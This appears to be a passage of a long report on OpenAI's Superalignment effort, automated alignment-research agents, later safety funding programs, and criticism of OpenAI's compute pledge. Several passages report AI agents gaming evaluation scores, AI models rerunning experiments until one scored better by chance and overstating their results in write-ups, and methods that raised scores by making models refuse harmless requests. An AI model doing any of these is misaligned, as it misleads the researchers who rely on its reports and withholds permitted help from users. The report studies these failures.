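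The agents' results depended heavily on how the researchers organized them. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their final PGR was a little under three times the human result. In earlier trials, the agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because it made them start full training runs before they had tested an idea's main assumption in a small experiment.

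The agents' lead over the human researchers is less impressive than it looks from the two scores. The two researchers spent a week tuning known methods and scored 0.23, whereas the agents could invent new methods and had many more hours. A human team trying to invent a method might have done much better.

### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues described five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97.

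The 0.93 method relies mostly on information already in the student model. It starts with a probe that searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that gives the same verdict when the two chatbot answers are swapped. Collin Burns developed this technique before joining OpenAI. The search uses no labels, so the method uses the majority of the teacher's labels to determine which end of the pattern means "better".

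The student then trains mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree. Next, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves it in the directions that raise this score, averaged over unlabeled examples:

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

*p* is the student's probability that answer A is better when A comes first, and *q* is its probability that B is better when B comes first. The first factor is higher when the student is consistent, and the second is higher when it is confident. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that favors whichever answer comes first might have 0.9 for both, for a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The final prediction combines 16 students trained with different random seeds.

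This fits Burns and colleagues' view that weak labels mainly indicate which of its abilities a student should use. It also shares the weakness of their confidence loss, because a student that consistently and confidently preferred flattering answers would get a high score.

A second method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and corrects its labels using Bayes' rule:

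P(A is better, given the label) ∝ P(the label, if A is better) × P(A is better)

The last term is the untrained student's own prediction. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.7 to A being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the corrected probability for A is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61, so the label still favors A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.21. The student trains on these corrected labels, then the method updates its estimate of the teacher's accuracy and repeats the process.

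The 0.75 method keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal measure of similarity. Wen and colleagues called this one of the more "alien" ideas, but part of it, checking whether an example's neighbors have the same label, resembles Lang and colleagues' 2024 theory. A simpler method trains first on the half the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all the examples. It reached 0.68, almost three times the best human score, which is another reason to think the human baseline was low.

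### How well the methods transferred

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test questions effectively became practice questions. Some agents also gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

A deeper problem with using PGR as a guide is that the server could calculate it only because it had the true answers, so the agents had feedback that a real weak supervisor would lack. Burns and colleagues had faced the same problem on a smaller scale in 2023.

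The methods' results on tasks the agents had not worked on are more informative. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging math solutions and computer code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math, but Anthropic reported that it made performance worse on code. It depended heavily on the untrained student's guesses, which were much poorer on code.

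Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, with the systems it uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the method tested was the label-correcting one, whose PGR was 0.78, so the trial provides no direct evidence about the 0.97 method. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description.

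Wen and colleagues thought the trial failed because Claude's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model to answer only A or B, and suspected that it would have shown more of what it knew if it had reasoned first. Burns and colleagues had hoped that weak-to-strong research would help with existing models. The trial doesn't support that hope, but it was a single test of one method and can't settle the question.

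### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen was an Anthropic fellow, Wen was now listed at Berkeley, and Leike was not an author. The agents had to train specific kinds of bad behavior out of small open models, rather than improve weak supervision.

Five agents, this time using Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities was disqualified.

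For each test, the score was

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

This is calculated like PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across tests, which is lower when results are uneven. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method doesn't improve the score on one of the tests, its geometric mean is zero.

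| Failure | What the model did wrong | Share closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a substitute for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Said things it knew were false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
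| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that Chen and colleagues had withheld from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every case the trained models behaved better in conversations with an AI auditor.

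For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years in the field and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the best human and agent ideas both involved training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything.

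The people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while each team of agents usually tried more than 150 methods and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat the comparison as a direct contest. Anthropic reported in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people 20%, but the human figure is the average of six ideas. Anthropic put the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea, which implies that this idea closed about 68% of the gap. In a better-controlled comparison, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. Both did about equally well, so the agents gained little from the researchers' suggestions.

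### What the August scores leave out

In the full results, the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them accuracy fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic still wrote that the agents fixed the failures without degrading the models' capabilities. The drops passed the check for lost capabilities because the samples were small and the check could only detect a loss of roughly 11 to 13 points or more.

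Higher scores also did not always mean safer behavior. On deception, the AI auditor rated the winning method no better than one from the middle of the ranking. On prompt injection, the winner improved by 6.6 points on the auditor's ten-point scale and the middle method by 6.2. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of the two failures, so they could not tell whether the benefits had really leveled off.

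Results were worse when agents worked with just one test. Three teams each used a different test while trying to make a model resist jailbreaks. All three improved on their own test, but the average change on the tests they had not used was close to zero.

In longer runs, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The best valid methods closed 21.6% of the gap on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. Other methods scored higher, up to 48.0% on the smaller model, but mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers excluded these methods under a rule they had set in advance.

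In the test most relevant to the Superalignment plan, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

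This resembles one step in OpenAI's planned chain of automated researchers. It was an easy step because the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and the early version had already had some training on alignment-related data. Chen and colleagues picked the winner by its score on the same kind of audit they used for the comparison, and they did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training. The result shows that an AI system can find a fix that needs few resources for known problems in a model slightly stronger than itself, but the experiment did not test whether small flaws would accumulate over many generations, as Mowshowitz had feared.

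### Research with and without a score

The April experiment supports, for one kind of work, Leike's premise that checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking those methods took them far less time than devising them would have. They expected checking to become harder if agents kept pursuing scores alone, and suggested training agents to keep their work understandable, which was also the aim of Kirchner's 2024 prover-verifier research.

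Wen and colleagues chose the problem because it had a clear score, and acknowledged that most alignment research does not. They hoped to get around this by finding a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, which they could then use to train agents to make vaguer judgments, such as which research projects are worth doing. But someone would have to show that the method also works where no true answers exist, and the uneven results on code and Claude Sonnet 4 give little reason to assume it would.

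Bowkis and colleagues cited the April experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents improve a measure, while people choose it and decide what the results mean. In their outline, agents would invent something like weak-to-strong generalization or PGR only at a later stage. By that standard, the 2026 agents did the work that followed the Superalignment team's main contribution.

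They also warned that evidence from many AI researchers may be less independent than it looks, because the agents share the same training. Someone who counted each result as separate support could become far too confident that a system was safe, even if every result was correct. The August agents showed some of this sameness, with 98% of their proposals on sycophancy using the same published technique.

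Chen and colleagues replied that their setting avoids the danger of flawed human judgment because they use an objective test to measure whether a fix works. That is true once people have chosen the test. But the August experiment also showed that this choice matters a lot, because agents given a single jailbreak test found fixes that barely helped on others. Choosing tests that represent safety well enough is one of the judgments people have to make without an objective score.

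### When a score was not enough

A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI asked two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with those of a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. That technique, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), turns feedback such as an error message into detailed guidance for the model being trained, instead of telling it only whether it succeeded.

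Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look stronger and more original than they were. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data still fell short of it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea.

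Epoch's agents and Anthropic's both had measurable goals, so their different results are probably due in large part to the standard each had to meet. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch's had to start from a strong method and match a successful new invention. Anthropic's experiments were also small and cheap, with training runs of under two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. That approach should work less well when each experiment is expensive.

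Neither trial covers research without an agreed score, a gap that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also points out. In two case studies from 2026, agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They handled all the engineering without help, but the paper's original authors rejected both results.

These findings may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye wrote that recent models did far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluation group METR that the abilities needed for AI research were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

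## Other funders and what the program added

OpenAI's $10 million was a sizable addition to alignment research funding in 2024, but other funders gave far more. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the main funders' grants totaled $111.2 million in 2024. The Fast Grants make up $9.9 million of that, or 9%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $63.6 million.

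These figures are rough. The total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is about $32 million a year for four companies, according to the same post. It may count some money twice, because Open Philanthropy also gives to two of the other funders on the list. It also assigns OpenAI's whole program to 2024, although tax records document only $4.9 million in payments that year. If only those payments were counted, OpenAI's share would be a little under 5%.

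The program mattered more for the kind of research OpenAI wanted. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* relays an analysis of recorded 2024 grants for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest donor. The grants totaled $28 million, and 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test how models behave and what they can do. That left about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability and scalable oversight. If the records were complete, OpenAI's program was about as large as Open Philanthropy's total spending on such work that year.

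### Earlier money for the same universities

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy gave almost $14.5 million to alignment projects on deep learning, the kind of AI that includes language models. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names 24 recipients, most of them at universities. Some of their topics, such as better human feedback and honest AI, resembled those OpenAI later listed.

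Seven of the 13 institutions that OpenAI's nonprofit paid in 2024 had a researcher on the 2022 list: Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton, Michigan, Cornell, the University of Texas at Austin and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. OpenAI may have funded different people there, but the subject was not new to these universities.

The FTX Future Fund, another early source of funding, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, then shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November.

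In October 2023, seven weeks before the Fast Grants, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in announcing another $10 million fund for AI safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That fund concentrated on evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a later group of 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million.

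### The programs that followed

Eric Schmidt, OpenAI's partner in the Fast Grants, later funded safety research through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he founded with Wendy Schmidt in 2024. In February 2025 it chose 27 projects for a $10 million program on testing and evaluating language models (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) describes a second call, with grants of up to $1 million for focused projects and $5 million or more for large teams.

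Open Philanthropy also expanded, offering roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas in its 2025 call for proposals, according to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which required even less work than OpenAI's short applications.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The fund had grown to £27 million when UK AISI announced the first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before experts reviewed the full proposals. It funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications, while OpenAI funded 1.9% of the applications it received.

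OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. In 2023 it had set the topics and picked the winners itself, but this time it left selection to UK AISI, and its money let more of the already reviewed projects go ahead. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that the field needed ideas that might not fit any one company's plans and that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. The awards reflect that aim. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behavior of AI systems.

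| Program | Money | Awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's deep learning projects, 2022 | $14.5 million | 24 named recipients | About $600,000 |
| OpenAI's Fast Grants, 2024 | $10 million | 50 | $200,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences' first program, 2025 | $10 million | 27 | About $370,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 | About £450,000 ($600,000) |

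OpenAI's awards were the smallest on average, which suited students better than large laboratories. The Alignment Project may not last either. UK AISI first said another round would open in the summer, but now says on the project's page that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

### Which programs have a link to the Fast Grants

No funder has described any of the later programs as a continuation of the Fast Grants. OpenAI did not mention the grants when it announced its gift to the Alignment Project or its 2026 fellowship, nor did Schmidt Sciences when it launched its own program. When Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project in July 2025, it attributed the decision to that earlier program of its own (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The same donor and company kept funding outside safety research, but that doesn't show that the Fast Grants led to the later programs.

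Ashwinee Panda's research is the clearest example of work that continued under another funder. Panda shared a Fast Grant at Princeton and later, while at the University of Maryland, received a grant from FAR.AI, a safety research organization. The new project aims to protect a model's safety training against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, nearly the same subject as the 2024 paper that OpenAI helped fund. The money came from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page.

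### The 2026 fellowship

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI invited applications for its Safety Fellowship, a pilot program that runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The terms are very different from those it offered graduate students in 2023.

| | Superalignment Fellowship | Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year | Just under five months |
| Open to | Graduate students | Researchers, engineers and practitioners |
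| Support | $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research | Monthly stipend and computing support, amounts not announced |
| Contact with OpenAI | Shared Slack workspace and planned office hours | Mentors throughout |
| Place of work | The student's university | Shared office in Berkeley, or remote |
| Expected result | Write-up of the research | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |

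The new fellowship offers more guidance but is much shorter. Five months is enough for a contained experiment, whereas a year's funding can let a doctoral student change research subjects. Its priority topics include safety evaluation, robustness, misuse and the oversight of AI agents, but no longer include weak-to-strong generalization or interpretability. Fellows receive credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems.

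OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25. The announcement doesn't give the number of places, and it predates the applications, so it has no information on whether the fellows are new to safety research, which would be the most useful fact for comparing the two programs.

Students also have other options now. MATS, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, offered a ten-week program in autumn 2026 with a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. OpenAI's 2023 fellowship came to $6,250 a month for the stipend and the same for computing. The monthly support is similar, but OpenAI's lasted about five times as long.

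### How fast the field grew

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers grew from 300 to 600, and the number of people in areas such as policy and advocacy grew from 100 to 500. For the 2025 figures, the author listed organizations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organization.

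The totals imply growth of 40% a year, partly because the later list includes organizations that the earlier one missed. Curves fitted to the new data give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for other staff. Those rates are too low because the model assumes that every organization had its current size from the day it opened, which overstates the size of the early field. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

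The totals also depend on who counts as a safety researcher. The analysis counts 15 technical staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behavior through its outputs. Many of them work on ordinary product training.

Published research grew faster than the workforce. A language model that sorted papers by title and abstract identified 48 on AI safety at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 it identified 999 before the last of the three conferences took place. The conferences also grew, but the share of papers about safety rose from 1.0% to 8.3%.

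By 2026, $10 million was no longer a large sum in this field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to donate $100 million in one year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

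Much of the new money depends on the success of the companies whose products the researchers study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen listed the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the exposed donors, and suspected that older funders such as Moskovitz also had large stakes in AI. One commenter thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI slowed down.

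### A research problem that other people took up

Defenders of the Superalignment effort can point to work that continued without the team. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon made a similar argument in April 2026, calling the company's alignment team "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". Roon said teams usually dissolve because of the people involved, not because the company has dropped their function. Asked whether the team still worked on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity), roon said it did so "no more or less than the original superalignment team".

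Mowshowitz, who quotes these remarks in *OpenAI #16*, accepted that the work was worthwhile. But he regarded most of it as ordinary alignment work for current and near-future models, and had never considered it a viable way to align a superintelligence. Roon gave no figures for the team's computing power, so the comparison with 2023 is hard to check.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization continued after OpenAI's money ran out. If it had stopped, that would have been good evidence against the defenders. Anthropic's agents worked on it in 2026, and new theory papers were still appearing that November, after the longest of the original grants should have ended. FAR.AI also used Open Philanthropy's money to fund Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is using weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go. His project avoids one weakness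 of the 2023 experiments, because AI systems play chess and Go better than any person.

It is less certain that research on the problem has produced anything companies can use. Anthropic's unsuccessful trial with Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence against the defenders' position.

Their claim about people is weaker. Panda was already in the field before OpenAI's grant, so the later award shows continued work but not recruitment. The only known alignment work by the clearest newcomers, Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora, dates from their grant period. Adrien Ecoffet, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper with eleven others, was still at OpenAI in April 2026. He had just led a group of researchers who suggested policy proposals for the company, but that doesn't establish whether his own research was about safety. A survey of all 50 awards could show that few newcomers stayed, but nobody has published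 one.

### What might have happened anyway

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year before the Fast Grants, and interest in AI safety was already rising quickly when OpenAI chose the grant winners. The biggest proportional jump in safety papers came at the 2024 conferences. Two of those three conferences had closed submissions before OpenAI's deadline for answering applicants, so the grants can't have caused most of that increase. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had a confirmed connection to a known safety organization or funder. Most of the growth came from researchers outside that network.

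The workforce estimates also leave little room for a large effect from the 50 awards. The field growth analysis counted 604 technical researchers, 120 more than the 484 its author had predicted for 2025 from a trend fitted in 2022. Those extra 120 reflect everything the old trend missed, including the effects of ChatGPT, the 50 technical staff at UK AISI and the organizations left off the earlier list. However, a grant could also have influenced people the count excludes, such as students.

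*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies since the beginning of 2023, though not all of them dealt only with AI. Given these new funders and Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants to many of the same universities, some of OpenAI's grant winners would probably have found money elsewhere.

But there is also evidence that money was short. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical work other than evaluations came to only about $9 million in 2024, and OpenAI turned away about 2,650 applicants. A year later Michael Belinsky, who runs Schmidt Sciences' program, still described the science of AI safety as "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". A funder launching a program has an obvious reason to say so, but the number of applicants suggests he was right about the demand for funding. The best test would be to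 compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Grants may have been valuable even if they only made research happen sooner. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years", because organizations need time to hire and plan. By that reasoning, helping a student start in 2024 instead of 2026 was a gain, even if another funder would eventually have paid.

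Others were more likely to have made similar grants than to have produced the equivalent of the team's first paper. Other donors could have funded the same kind of work. Another group might also have found the weak-to-strong problem, but Burns and colleagues gave researchers a specific experiment, a measure and code that they could copy cheaply. Most of the researchers who took it up had no known OpenAI funding. The paper probably influenced more research than the $10 million in grants did.

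### The charge of false reassurance

A more serious complaint from critics is that the 2023 announcement did harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have pressed OpenAI to slow down, and by keeping talented researchers at a company that soon gave up on their team. The best evidence for this appeared in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long investigation of Sam Altman, published in the New Yorker in April 2026.

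According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize in spring 2023 and argued for an in-house team instead. The computing power OpenAI then pledged could have been worth more than a billion dollars, at least a hundred times the Fast Grants. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. Leike, who called the team "a pretty effective retention tool," complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

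Leike led the team, so his remark deserves weight, although he now works for a competitor. Most of the team already worked on alignment at OpenAI, so the promise probably did more to keep researchers there than to draw them away from other safety groups. Any harm to the field would then be the loss of work they could have done elsewhere during those ten months. The later moves to Anthropic limited how long that loss lasted.

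OpenAI disputed the claim that it reserved its better hardware for products. It had already defended its 20% pledge in a 2024 letter to US senators, who had asked whether it would honor the commitment. OpenAI wrote that it was keeping the promise and had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company over several years. This is broader than either version in the original announcement, because both versions concerned superintelligence, while the letter referred to AI safety in general.

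Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff" but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The magazine's article also claimed that OpenAI had dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. The Next Web reported that the company had not publicly responded to the article's specific claims. In a later blog post, Altman welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

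OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship a few hours after the New Yorker article appeared, which made it look like a response. The company may well have timed the announcement deliberately, but it almost certainly started planning the program before that day, since the fellowship was to last five months and already had an office, mentors and an application form.

It is harder to show that the pledge reassured anyone. The clearest case is Mowshowitz, who welcomed the commitment in 2023 but in 2026 put his account of the team under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". The senators also took the pledge seriously enough to ask about it. None of this establishes that anyone would have acted differently without the pledge, and Shapira's call for a pause in July 2023 shows that some people were not reassured.

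OpenAI has not published records showing that it supplied the promised compute, though such records would be the best evidence against the critics. The critics' charge applies least to the grants, since at least $4.9 million reached outside institutions. The compute pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still answer the larger complaint by publishing how much it has spent on aligning superintelligence and which teams received it.
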